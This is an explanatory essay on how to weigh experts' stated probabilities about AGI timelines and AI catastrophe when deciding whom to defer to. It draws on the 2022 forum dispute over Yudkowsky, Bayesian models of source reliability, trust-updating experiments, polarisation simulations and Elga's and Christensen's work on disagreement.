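# How much an expert's stated credences should count in deciding whom to defer to on AI timelines and risk

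## The question and the terms it uses

Most people who have to act on forecasts about artificial intelligence cannot judge the arguments behind them, so they defer to experts. The forecasts that matter most are about when AI will match or pass human ability and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Well-informed people disagree widely on both, so anyone who defers must decide whom to defer to and how much.

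A grantmaker choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention might hear from two experts, one who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 99% and another who puts it at 5%. She cannot tell which of them has the better argument, but the difference matters because preventing pandemics protects the long-run future only if people survive AI. They survive in 1 case in 100 if the first expert is right and in 95 if the second is, so the long-run value of the same pandemic grant differs by a factor of 95. The same calculation applies to a student choosing between the two fields as a career.

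The mathematician Timothy Gowers was in a similar position when he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he joined because he did not know how worried he should be. Climate change had long troubled him more, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate. He responded by reading the arguments, which is the best approach when there is time. A funder with a deadline will still be relying on someone else's judgment.

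A few terms make the problem easier to state.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | A degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability from 0 to 1 | For someone with a credence of 0.05 in an AI catastrophe, odds of 19 to 1 against it are fair |
| Stated credence | The probability an expert reports, which may differ from the one the expert acts on | An expert says 10% in an interview and plans as if the chance were 30% |
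| Deference | Letting another person's view shape your belief or action because you think that person is better placed to judge | A grantmaker at 20% hears a trusted expert say 60%, and moves to 40% |
| Deference weight | How much influence one expert's view gets over your belief or action, relative to other experts and to yourself | A weight of 0.3 on the expert at 99% and 0.7 on the expert at 5% gives 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 0.33 |
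| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and frequencies | Of 100 claims to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70 turn out true |
| Brier score | The squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better | A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not |

The simplest use of a deference weight is in a weighted average of experts' credences. A funder might instead give 30% of its budget to projects that one expert recommends, without calculating a combined probability.

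Calibration and the Brier score measure different things. Someone who answers 50% to a long run of questions, half of which turn out true, is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely. Their average Brier score is 0.25. Someone who says 90% each time and is right nine times in ten is equally well calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of 0.09. The Brier score penalizes very confident forecasts heavily when they are wrong. A 99% forecast scores 0.0001 if the event happens and 0.98 if it does not.

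Both measures can be calculated only once outcomes are known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock holds forecasters to account by tying the forecast to something objective, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is of little use when the forecast is the death of all humans. The grantmaker can score her two experts on other questions, but she can't score them on this one in time to help her.

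### How far apart the estimates are

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named level of capability, and forecasters name different levels. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel about a demanding one, artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050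 if they do. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Those years assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the medians therefore gives a chance of AGI by 2050 of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, rather than an even chance. The result is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The survey closed on 11 May 2026, some months before the individual forecasts that follow.

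Those are mostly much earlier. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, and by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In a conversation published as Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone in the next three years. In that scenario, AI systems speed up AI research so much that about ten years of progress happens in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%.

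Hassabis and Erdil could both be right, if AI reaches human-level cognition by 2029 and full automation takes another eleven years. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree more clearly. They were discussing the same event over roughly the same period, and their figures differ by a factor of at least two and a half. According to Patel, both thought the gap was fairly small, because a serious plan is needed either way.

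Estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary even more. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave his in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted his in September 2026. Harford quotes Hubinger's estimate and adds forecasts from AIRO, a project in which AI systems make the predictions. Several other estimates circulate second-hand, including those collected in Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

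| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | The next year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Patel |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | The next decade | Above 10% | Harford |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | AI kills around a billion people | By 2030; by 2050 | Under 0.5%; under 5% | Harford |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | A catastrophic outcome | Not given | 10–25% | Scribner |
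| Geoffrey Hinton, neural-network pioneer | "Doom" | Not given | 10–20% | Scribner |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | "Doom" | Not given | 99.99% | Scribner |

Christiano and Hubinger give similar percentages, but for different events and over different periods. One estimate is for losing control to AI and the other for being killed by it. Christiano's 10% is an annual risk, which would come to 65% over a decade if it stayed constant, though he did not suggest that it would. His figure also allows for the chance that developers slow down; if they continue at full speed, he puts the risk significantly above 10%. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hinton, whose number is among the most quoted, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

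### Evidence about the claim and evidence about the expert

Suppose the grantmaker starts by giving equal weight to her two experts, one at 99% and the other at 5%, which puts her own estimate at 52%. She then wonders whether a careful reasoner would be 99% certain about something that has never happened. If she therefore cuts the first expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.2 and gives the rest to the second, her estimate falls to about 24%.

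She has used the 99% figure twice. She raised her estimate because she took the figure as evidence about AI, and lowered it because the figure also made her trust the expert less. A low figure can reduce trust too. Someone who already has good reason to think the danger is grave could hear 5% and conclude that the expert has missed something.

Few people dispute that experts' credences are evidence about AI; if they weren't, there would be no point in deferring to experts on probabilities. People disagree about the move from 0.5 to 0.2, which may be sound reasoning about who is reliable or an excuse to ignore people who say surprising things.

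### The 2022 dispute

In June 2022 several researchers argued over that step on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good with their money and careers. The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to develop and popularise the worry that AI might wipe out humanity, and who had begun to write that this was virtually certain. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, started the argument. It argued that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about it longer than anyone, but he gave a hand-picked list of Yudkowsky's past forecasts that he considered wrong or overconfident. Garfinkel's own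 credence in an existential catastrophe this century from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) was in the low to middle single digits, in per cent. He later conceded that the post had done little to show how to weigh Yudkowsky's long study against his mixed record, and so had not supported its main claim well enough.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, agreed that many people leaned on Yudkowsky too heavily and that Yudkowsky tended towards overconfidence, but he objected to the method. Ngo argued that people who break new ground make large claims and get some of them wrong, so a mixed record is "the price of entry", and that most people with cleaner records never made a large claim. He thought deference on big questions was mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously, and much less useful for settling on a probability. Later in the exchange he proposed weighing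 experts by the quality of the advice they give. Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from having credences that deserve unusual weight. He wrote that people also need to know whether the risk of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, thought Ngo's position suited researchers, who need new ideas, better than people with decisions to make. One of his examples in the thread under Garfinkel's post was the grantmaker's sum. Shah took Yudkowsky's credence in doom to be something like 99.99%, in which case work against pandemics affects the long-run future in only 1 world in 10,000. On Shah's own credence, which was below 50%, the discount is less than a factor of two. After a long exchange he summed up his position in three claims:

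1. In practice, an expert's beliefs and credences are relevant information for deciding what weight to give that expert.
2. Garfinkel's post provides relevant information about Yudkowsky's beliefs. (Shah took no stand here on how far people should defer to Yudkowsky.)
3. The weights matter to people who need to make decisions now, though usually not very much to researchers.

Shah also wrote that someone could refuse on principle to use beliefs in setting weights, but that this would be a pretty controversial stance, and one he did not share. That remark concerns where the burden of proof lies and does not refute the refusal. His claim that beliefs are relevant is also modest, since even a fact that moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.49 is relevant, and he said he would combine beliefs with other signs of a good adviser. The three claims leave open the harder question of how much a credence should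 move the weight.

### Why there is no neutral default

Garfinkel considered something close to treating every expert alike: giving a lot of weight to the average view among smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He thought this was better than following Yudkowsky but still far from ideal, because some people deserve more weight than others and because selection may have skewed the group towards high estimates. People who find the danger implausible tend not to spend years studying it.

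Equal weighting also doesn't determine a single estimate. The plain average of 99% and 5% is 52%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds, a standard alternative, gives about 70%. If the grantmaker then adds three people who all say 5% to her panel, the plain average drops to 24% and the median to 5%. Adding them has the same effect as cutting the weight on the expert at 99% from a half to a fifth. Her doubts about that expert had already led her to that lower weight, but changing the panel applies it less openly.

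Rules about who counts as an expert do not solve this problem for her. If she counts only people with academic posts in machine learning, she gives no weight to Yudkowsky, who has no conventional credentials, and that is severe treatment of someone who did so much to found the subject. Counting only people who work full time on AI risk would exclude the economists and many of the industry figures on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

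She also can't avoid the problem by deferring to nobody, because she would then have to rely on her own judgment, and she began by admitting that she could not judge the arguments. Even someone who sets out to read them has to choose what to read first, and that choice can depend a good deal on chance. Gowers had been avoiding *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, until a fellow mathematician gave him a copy at a conference dinner. He finished it within a day and rebuilt his essay around it.

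The grantmaker has to judge experts either way, so the question is which facts about them she may use. Hardly anyone objects to her counting their years of study or past forecasts, but counting their current beliefs on the question she wants them to answer is much more contentious.

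## How a stated credence can be evidence about the expert

Shah claims that an expert's beliefs bear on how much weight the expert deserves. This follows if reliable and unreliable people tend to answer the same question differently and the listener has some reason to expect one answer over another. What a person says should then change the listener's estimate of how reliable that person is.

Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn's *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of someone who says that the Earth is flat. Hearing this should make a listener slightly more inclined to believe it and less inclined to trust the speaker. The paper calls the second change belief-based updating, which means raising or lowering trust in a source according to how plausible its claims already seem to you. Some papers call it expectation-based updating.

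Either premise can fail. If everyone who talked about AI repeated the same consensus figure, hearing it would not help anyone tell careful forecasters from careless ones. A listener with no expectations would have nothing to compare an answer with. The grantmaker has some expectations, even though she can't judge the technical arguments. She may think, for example, that large changes usually take longer than enthusiasts expect, which would make some answers more surprising to her than others. Critics object that it is circular to use an opinion on the very question in dispute, but they are objecting to the use of her expectations, not to the arithmetic.

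Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the argument exact:

odds of reliability afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that a reliable person would say this ÷ chance that an unreliable person would)

If a reliable person is half as likely as an unreliable one to say what the speaker said, hearing it halves the odds that the speaker is reliable. This rule applies to any statement, including a percentage, but the two probabilities are hard to estimate.

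### The Bovens–Hartmann model

In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a model that derives both chances from numbers a listener could plausibly supply. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares it with its main rival. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source answers yes or no to a claim. A reliable source always gives the true answer, while an unreliable one answers as if by tossing a coin, possibly a biased one, whatever the truth is. Merdes and colleagues acknowledge that real people seldom answer at random. The coin represents the listener's ignorance of how an unreliable source arrives at an answer.

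The listener supplies three numbers:

- *h*, her credence in the claim before she hears the answer
- *r*, her credence that the source is reliable
- *a*, the chance that an unreliable source would say yes

She treats the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source as independent beforehand, since the date at which some technology arrives does not normally affect whether a given person is a good judge of it. If the source says yes, Bayes' rule gives:

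credence in the claim = *h* × [*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] ÷ [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

credence that the source is reliable = *hr* ÷ [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

Suppose the grantmaker asks a forecaster she knows little about whether AGI will arrive by 2030, and the forecaster says yes. Before asking, she gave the claim a credence of 0.1 and the forecaster an even chance of being reliable. She also thought an unreliable forecaster would say yes half the time.

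| Forecaster | AGI by 2030 | Probability beforehand | Chance of a yes | Probability of this case and a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | True | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Reliable | False | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreliable | True | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Unreliable | False | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

The last column adds up to 0.30, the overall chance of hearing yes. The chance that she hears yes and the claim is true is 0.075, so hearing yes raises her credence in AGI by 2030 from 0.1 to 0.075 ÷ 0.30 = 0.25. The chance that she hears yes and the forecaster is reliable is 0.05, so the same answer lowers her credence in his reliability from 0.5 to 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.17.

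If he had said no, her credence in the claim would have dropped to about 0.04 and her credence in his reliability would have risen to 0.64. Two forecasters she initially considered equally reliable would end up at 0.17 and 0.64, with the lower figure for the one who disagreed with her, before anyone had checked either answer against events.

A speaker can make an unlikely claim without losing the listener's trust. A reliable source affirms a claim exactly when it is true, so the listener expects a reliable source to affirm it with probability *h*, the probability that it is true. The listener expects an unreliable source to affirm it with probability *a*. When a source affirms the claim, the listener therefore trusts the source less only if *h* is smaller than *a*, and just as much as before if the two are equal. The next table holds *h* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.5 and varies *a*.

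| Chance that an unreliable source says yes | Reliability after a yes | Credence in the claim after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The same surprising answer can raise or lower trust in an expert, depending on how readily a poor judge would have given it. This lends some support to Ngo's defence of people who break new ground. Someone who warned about AI when hardly anyone else did was saying what few careless people said. Once the warning is common, it is a much weaker sign of insight, because people can repeat it without thinking hard about AI. The grantmaker therefore has to estimate how likely careless commentators are to make a claim, as well as how likely the claim is to be true, and her first estimate may be the less reliable one.

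The model also assumes that reliable sources are never wrong, so it penalizes experts too heavily for surprising answers to difficult questions. If a reliable forecaster is right only 80% of the time, the expert's yes in the grantmaker's example lowers his reliability to 0.34 instead of 0.17, and raises her credence in the claim to just 0.17. If reliable forecasters are right only 60% of the time, his reliability barely moves, from 0.5 to 0.46, and her credence in the claim rises only to 0.12. Long-range forecasts about AI are probably hard for the best judges too, so a surprising forecast is only weak evidence that the expert is a poor judge.

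### Counting the same doubt twice

After the forecaster says yes, the grantmaker's credence in AGI by 2030 should be 0.25, which she gets by putting her original trust of 0.5 into the formula. It is easy to make the mistake of using the lower trust of 0.17 instead, because after a yes the forecaster is probably unreliable. That gives a credence of about 0.13.

Her credence of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9. With her original trust in the forecaster, a yes is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.75 against 0.25), so the odds become 3 to 9, a credence of 0.25. With the lowered trust, a yes is only 1.4 times as likely (0.58 against 0.42), so the odds become 1.4 to 9. Lowering her trust counts her initial doubt about the claim twice, first in the 1 to 9 and again in the drop from 3 to 1.4. She doesn't need to discount the yes further, because the original calculation already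 allowed for the chance that the forecaster was tossing a coin.

She should apply the lower trust to his other claims. If she is at 50% on an unrelated question and he then answers yes, her credence should rise to 58%. It would have risen to 75% if he had never mentioned AGI, and to 82% if he had said that AGI would not arrive by 2030. These figures assume that he is reliable on both questions or on neither. A forecast about AGI is presumably better evidence of his judgment on other AI forecasts than of his judgment on vaccines.

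The grantmaker did not necessarily make the same mistake earlier, when she cut one expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.2 and her estimate fell from 52% to 24%. Her 52% was an average of only the two experts' figures, so cutting the weight was the only way to include her own doubts. If she had also included her own initial estimate in the average, cutting the weight because the expert disagreed with that estimate would have counted it twice. In either case, the averaging does not show that 0.2 is the right weight.

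### Sources that are worse than chance, and biased ones

In the Bovens–Hartmann model the worst a source can be is uninformative. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere proposed a model in which a source can be worse than that. A source's accuracy, *x*, can be anything from 0 (always wrong) through 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right), and the listener spreads her belief over the whole range. If *m* is the average accuracy she expects, a yes changes her credence in the claim to:

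*hm* ÷ [*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)]

Each possible accuracy *x* then gains or loses weight by the factor:

[*hx* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *x*)] ÷ [*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)]

If *h* is below one half, this shifts weight towards the low accuracies.

Simulations with this model usually start with the listener expecting the source's accuracy to be two-thirds, and treating higher accuracies as more likely than lower ones. If the source affirms a claim to which she gives a credence of 0.1, her credence rises to 0.18 and the accuracy she expects falls to 0.55. If the source then affirms a second, unrelated claim to which she also gives 0.1, expected accuracy falls to 0.45, which is below chance. She now treats the source's affirmation of a claim as evidence against it, so when the source affirms a third claim, her credence in it falls from 0.5 to 0.45. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, the first two affirmations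 would lower her probability that the source is reliable from 0.5 to 0.04, but the third would still raise her credence in the claim from 0.5 to 0.52.

Treating a source's claims as evidence for the opposite makes sense for a salesman with a reason to mislead, but it is hard to defend for a sincere forecaster who has only said two surprising things. Merdes and colleagues note that if systematic liars are rare, a model that leaves them out may produce more accurate beliefs, because it rules out mistaking an honest source for a liar. For experts on AI, it seems better to assume that their reliability is no worse than chance.

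Bias can also cause error. Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, describe a politician who has repeatedly defended their own party's disastrous policies. Asked about one of the party's successful policies, the politician will surely praise it, but a listener who tracks only reliability would expect another wrong answer. In Young and de-Wit's model, an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial non-expert answers at random, and a biased source says whatever favours its side. An implausible claim can therefore reflect either bias or a lack of expertise. If the claim suits the speaker's side, the listener suspects bias and lowers their estimate of the speaker's expertise by less than they otherwise would.

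Young and de-Wit tested the model on 145 people, who read dialogues in which a source with a known political leaning praised or condemned a government policy. The participants judged how far the listener should believe the source. Their average answers were within 0.10 of the model's predictions in every condition.

AI experts have leanings too, because some have spent their careers warning about the technology and others have built companies to sell it. An extreme credence that fits the expert's leaning is weaker evidence about the expert's competence, but also weaker evidence about AI. The grantmaker should give more weight to a credence that goes against the leaning. To do this, she has to know which way the expert leans, which is not obvious for the head of an AI company who warns of catastrophe.

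### How people respond to surprising claims

People do something like belief-based updating without formulas. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, gave participants short texts in which someone made a claim. In one, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict said that the best remedy for a severe cough was plenty to drink (expected) or valium (unexpected). In Experiments 1a and 2a, participants rated how convincing the claim was before and after they learned who had made it. In Experiments 1b and 2b, other participants rated the speaker's reliability before and after they heard the claim. All ratings ran from 0 to 10. The effect size in the table is the average change divided by its standard deviation, and the brackets give the 95% most credible values.

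| Experiment | People | Rating | Average change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 99 | Claim, from a reliable source | +1.84 (1.37 to 2.30) | 1.31 |
| 1a | 99 | Claim, from an unreliable source | −0.72 (−1.15 to −0.29) | −0.49 |
| 1b | 131 | Source, after an expected claim | +0.45 (0.18 to 0.74) | 0.49 |
| 1b | 131 | Source, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 (−1.43 to −0.80) | −0.82 |
| 2a | 79 | Claim, from a reliable source | +2.23 (1.76 to 2.70) | 1.58 |
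| 2a | 79 | Claim, from an unreliable source | −1.73 (−2.28 to −1.18) | −1.08 |
| 2b | 79 | Source, after an expected claim | +0.51 (0.20 to 0.83) | 0.56 |
| 2b | 79 | Source, after an unexpected claim | −0.20 (−0.64 to 0.22) | −0.18 |

Unreliable speakers made claims less convincing, which the Olsson–Angere model allows and the Bovens–Hartmann model does not. Expected claims raised trust in both samples. Unexpected claims clearly lowered trust in the first sample, drawn largely from Lund University's mailing lists. This result, which matters most for the dispute over Yudkowsky, did not replicate in the second sample, drawn from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, where the result was too imprecise to confirm an effect or rule one out. The claims may have surprised the second group less. Participants in Experiment 1a initially rated the unexpected claims 2.96 out of 10 on average, while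 those in Experiment 2a rated them 4.31, not far below the midpoint. Under both models, a claim that seems nearly as likely as not should reduce trust only slightly.

Experiment 3 tested, without mentioning reliability, whether a surprising claim affects how people judge the speaker's next one. In one story, some of the 416 participants read that a nurse had recommended valium for a cough, and others read that he had recommended fluids. All then rated his statement that a new medicine prevents heart attacks and strokes. Across five such stories, the second claim scored 0.64 points lower after an unexpected first claim than after an expected one, an effect size of 0.38 (0.14 to 0.63). This use of lowered trust is consistent with the arithmetic because the second claim was different from the first. Comparisons with a third group, which saw no first claim, were inconclusive, so it is unclear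 whether the expected claim raised the second claim's rating or the unexpected one lowered it.

Each participant in Collins and colleagues' first four experiments rated only claims or only sources, so the researchers could not see whether one person's belief rose while the same person's trust fell. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) measured both in the same people, with expert forecasters as the sources. The researchers told 100 people that the historical rate of stock market crashes was 5%, then asked how likely a crash was within six months. The average answer was 32%, and participants put the reliability of economists at 60%. When an economist predicted a crash, participants thought a crash more likely and the economist less reliable. As two more economists independently predicted a crash, trust in the first recovered.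 A second experiment with another 100 people found the same pattern.

The Bovens–Hartmann model produces that dip and recovery. With the grantmaker's numbers, her credence that a forecaster is reliable falls from 0.5 to 0.17 after he says yes, then rises to 0.33 when a second independent forecaster agrees and to 0.5 when a third does. By then her credence in the claim is 0.75.

People can recognize which of two sources is better without relying on it more. In *Whom to trust?*, Krogulska, Izdebska and colleagues (2023) had people answer true-or-false trivia questions while seeing answers attributed to two earlier participants, one right 83% of the time and the other right half the time. In all three experiments, more people correctly named the better source afterwards than named the wrong one. They copied its answers more often in only one experiment, in which they had studied the correct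 answers immediately beforehand. In the other two, they had either studied the correct answers a day earlier or had only an opening round of easy questions to go on, and they copied both sources about equally. Similarly, a funder may know which of two advisers has better judgment and still give them the same influence.

### Three ways to estimate reliability

The fact that people do this doesn't make it a good way to form accurate beliefs. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) compares this belief-based updating with two alternatives. The best method, when available, is to compare a source's past answers with what happened, as a manufacturer does when it tries a pregnancy test on many women and counts the hits and false alarms. This outcome-based method needs events that recur and that someone can observe. A listener can also use it indirectly, by judging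 a source on traits that went with accuracy in other people. Failing that, a listener can give every unknown source the same moderate trust, say a two-thirds chance of being right, and never change it. The rough justification is that nobody would bother to listen to other people if they weren't right more often than wrong.

The grantmaker has no past outcomes to use for the question of whether AI will kill everyone, so she is choosing between fixed trust, belief-based updating, and a mixture of the two.

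Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, compared the strategies by simulating listeners who each heard ten yes-or-no reports about one claim from a single source. The listeners began with a trust of about two-thirds. The researchers varied the source's true accuracy and scored each listener's final belief using the Brier score. Listeners that revised their trust using the Olsson–Angere model did about as well as those that kept it fixed, and slightly worse when the source was right much more than half the time. In their later summary, von Sydow and colleagues called the results "disastrous" for the idea that belief-based updating is a good strategy.

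The equations show why the agents gained so little. They began at 50% on the claim, where neither answer is surprising, so the first report doesn't change their trust in the source. If that report is a yes, it raises an agent's belief in the claim to about 67%. The agent then judges the second report against a belief that came entirely from the first, so it is checking the source against itself. A consistent liar passes this test as easily as a consistent truth-teller, because an agent that starts out mildly trusting sees only that the reports agree with each other. Merdes and colleagues ran similar simulations with both models and concluded that neither can build an accurate estimate of reliability from nothing.

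Agents that revised their trust did better when the researchers told them how often claims of this kind were true. They were then somewhat more accurate than agents that kept their trust fixed, although errors stayed large across much of the range. But Merdes and colleagues found that when the claim was very likely or very unlikely from the start, updating agents relied so heavily on that expectation that they virtually ignored the reports.

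The grantmaker should therefore ask where her 10% came from. If it rests on separate evidence, such as how long earlier technologies took to spread, she can learn something about experts by comparing their credences with it. But if she took it from the first persuasive person she read, the comparison mostly measures how closely the experts agree with that person.

### Polarisation

In the 2024 simulations, Hahn and colleagues put the same agents into networks of 30, 60 or 90, where each agent had a few neighbours. All the agents began 50% confident in one claim. At each of 50 steps, an agent had a 10% chance of receiving evidence from the world, which was right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time, depending on the run. An agent more than 80% confident either way had a 25% chance of telling its neighbours that the claim was true or that it was false. Less confident agents said nothing. Agents revised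 their trust in sources in some populations and kept it at 0.66 in others. Every agent also had a "shadow" that received the same evidence from the world but never communicated, which let the researchers isolate the effect of communication. They ran each combination 100 times.

Revising trust made surprisingly little difference to accuracy, but it clearly increased polarisation. Hahn and colleagues counted a population as polarised if it ended with at least one agent's credence above 99.9% and at least one below 0.1%. Among shadow agents, populations with fixed trust never polarised, while some of those that revised their trust did. Communication produced polarisation whether trust was fixed or revised, and its effect was much larger than that of revising trust. Together, communication and trust revision produced more polarisation than the sum of their separate effects. Polarisation also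 grew with the size of the network, though accuracy did not change systematically with size. The overall pattern held when the researchers varied the threshold for speaking, the balance between evidence and communication, and the structure of the network.

von Sydow and colleagues followed the beliefs of 50 such agents step by step. Communicating agents that revised their trust moved towards the truth faster at first, and then those with fixed trust caught up. When the world's evidence was right 66% of the time, the fixed-trust agents overtook them. In some runs the updaters had split into opposed groups, and the split was stable because agents on each side had come to treat reports from the other as evidence for their own view.

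These agents had no loyalties and no aim except accuracy, but an observer who saw them discount their opponents could easily have accused them of bias. Something similar could happen between people who expect AI to be catastrophic and people who don't, if each side lowers its trust in the other for saying things it finds implausible. Experiment 3 by Collins and colleagues suggests that the distrust would carry over to whatever the other side said next. The harm is mainly to the group, because a field in which everyone adjusts their trust this way can lose the ability to correct its errors, while a single funder who does so may lose little accuracy.

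The simulated agents also take a shortcut, which may cause some of the trouble. After each report they revise their belief in the claim and their trust in the source, then treat the two as unrelated when the next report comes in. But the report has linked them, because the source that affirmed the claim is more likely to be reliable if the claim is true. Suppose the forecaster in the Bovens–Hartmann example says yes a second time, after rethinking the question from scratch. A listener who considers both answers together, starting from her original estimates, reaches 36%. One who takes the shortcut reaches 32%, because the claim has already lowered her trust in the forecaster and she uses that lowered trust to judge the same claim again. This is a version of counting the prior twice. The shortcut also makes the result depend on the order of the reports. People who cannot remember every past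 report probably take it too.

### From yes-or-no claims to percentages

These models and simulations concern sources that say yes or no, while the experts in the AI dispute give percentages. A simulated agent at 81% and one at 99.9% send their neighbours the same message, and an agent at 30% sends none. Garfinkel wanted to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%, and simulated agents can communicate that difference by saying no or yes. They can't communicate the difference between 5% and 0.01%, or between 81% and Yudkowsky's near-certainty, though a funder might act differently on each. The experiments have the same limitation. The experts in the study by Madsen and colleagues made categorical forecasts (a biologist was "completely certain" that Norway's salmon would increase), so the study doesn't test how people treat an economist who puts the chance of a crash at 30%.

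The definition of reliability has to change as well. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a reliable source is one whose answer is true. A forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe is not true or false in that sense, and the forecaster could have excellent judgment whether or not the catastrophe happens. For percentages, the two chances in Bayes' rule become the chance that a good forecaster would state this figure on this question and the chance that a poor one would. The warning against counting the same doubt twice still applies, as does the risk of feedback, in which agreement with a forecaster raises trust in that forecaster, and the trust then strengthens the belief they agreed with.

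The sizes of the simulated effects do not carry over in the same way. Agents that could say "60%" would pass on their doubts along with their opinions, which might reduce polarisation. But they would also have more to disagree about. An agent at 81% might come to distrust one at 99.9%, even though both would have answered yes to a yes-or-no question. The simulations by Hahn and colleagues cannot show which effect would be larger, because their agents never state a number.

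## Whether your own opinion may count against an expert

Suppose the grantmaker reads about AI for a month and decides that the chance of catastrophe is 5%. She then hears an expert say 99%, concludes that the expert is a poor judge, and gives the expert little weight. Critics call this circular, because she has used her own opinion on the disputed question to dismiss someone who disagrees with her. The expert could dismiss her in the same way, and neither would learn from the other.

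The philosopher David Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, proposes the independence principle, a rule against counting your own opinion against an expert's. When people disagree, each should judge the other's opinion "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief" before deciding how far to change their own. The grantmaker may consider the expert's training, past forecasts, biases and knowledge of the evidence. She may also consider facts about her own reasoning, such as how long she spent on it and how often she has been right about similar questions. But she may not argue that the expert must be wrong because the risk is 5%. That argument would let people dismiss any number of experts in a field they knew little about.

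Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, turns a similar idea into a rule for setting probabilities. People who learn of a disagreement should give themselves the same probability of being right that they would have given, for a disagreement of this kind, before they had worked on the question or heard the other person's answer. Elga calls two people peers if that probability is 50%, and he calls his rule the equal weight view. The name is a little misleading, because the rule gives equal weight only to peers. A novice who would have expected to be right in only one dispute in ten with a specialist should now give herself a 10% chance of being right. Someone who formed an opinion before ever hearing of the other person can still apply the rule by estimating what they would have expected without having reasoned about the question.

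Elga does not try to explain how to judge an adviser's ability, which he considers a huge question with different answers in different fields. He and Christensen can therefore tell the grantmaker what to leave out when she sets an expert's weight, but not what the weight should be.

### Bootstrapping

Elga defends his rule with the example of two friends who watch horse races and, as far as either knows, judge them equally well. Suppose one of them is 70% confident that he is right whenever they disagree about which horse won. After 100 disagreements, he would be practically certain that he had been right more often than his friend, and would conclude that he was the better judge, although nobody had told him the result of any race. Elga finds this absurd and compares it to the fallacy philosophers call bootstrapping, in which someone tests a source of beliefs against its own output. The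 conclusion would be just as absurd if he really were the better judge, because comparing his answers with his friend's gives him no evidence of it.

A disagreement can still be a reason to trust someone less. Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) describes two people with watches of the same make and age, both of which have worked well so far. One watch shows 4:10 and the other 4:20. Each owner now has a reason to doubt the other's watch, and an equally good reason to doubt their own. Likewise, the gap between the grantmaker's 5% and the expert's 99% may be a reason for her to trust the expert less, but it is also a reason to trust herself less.

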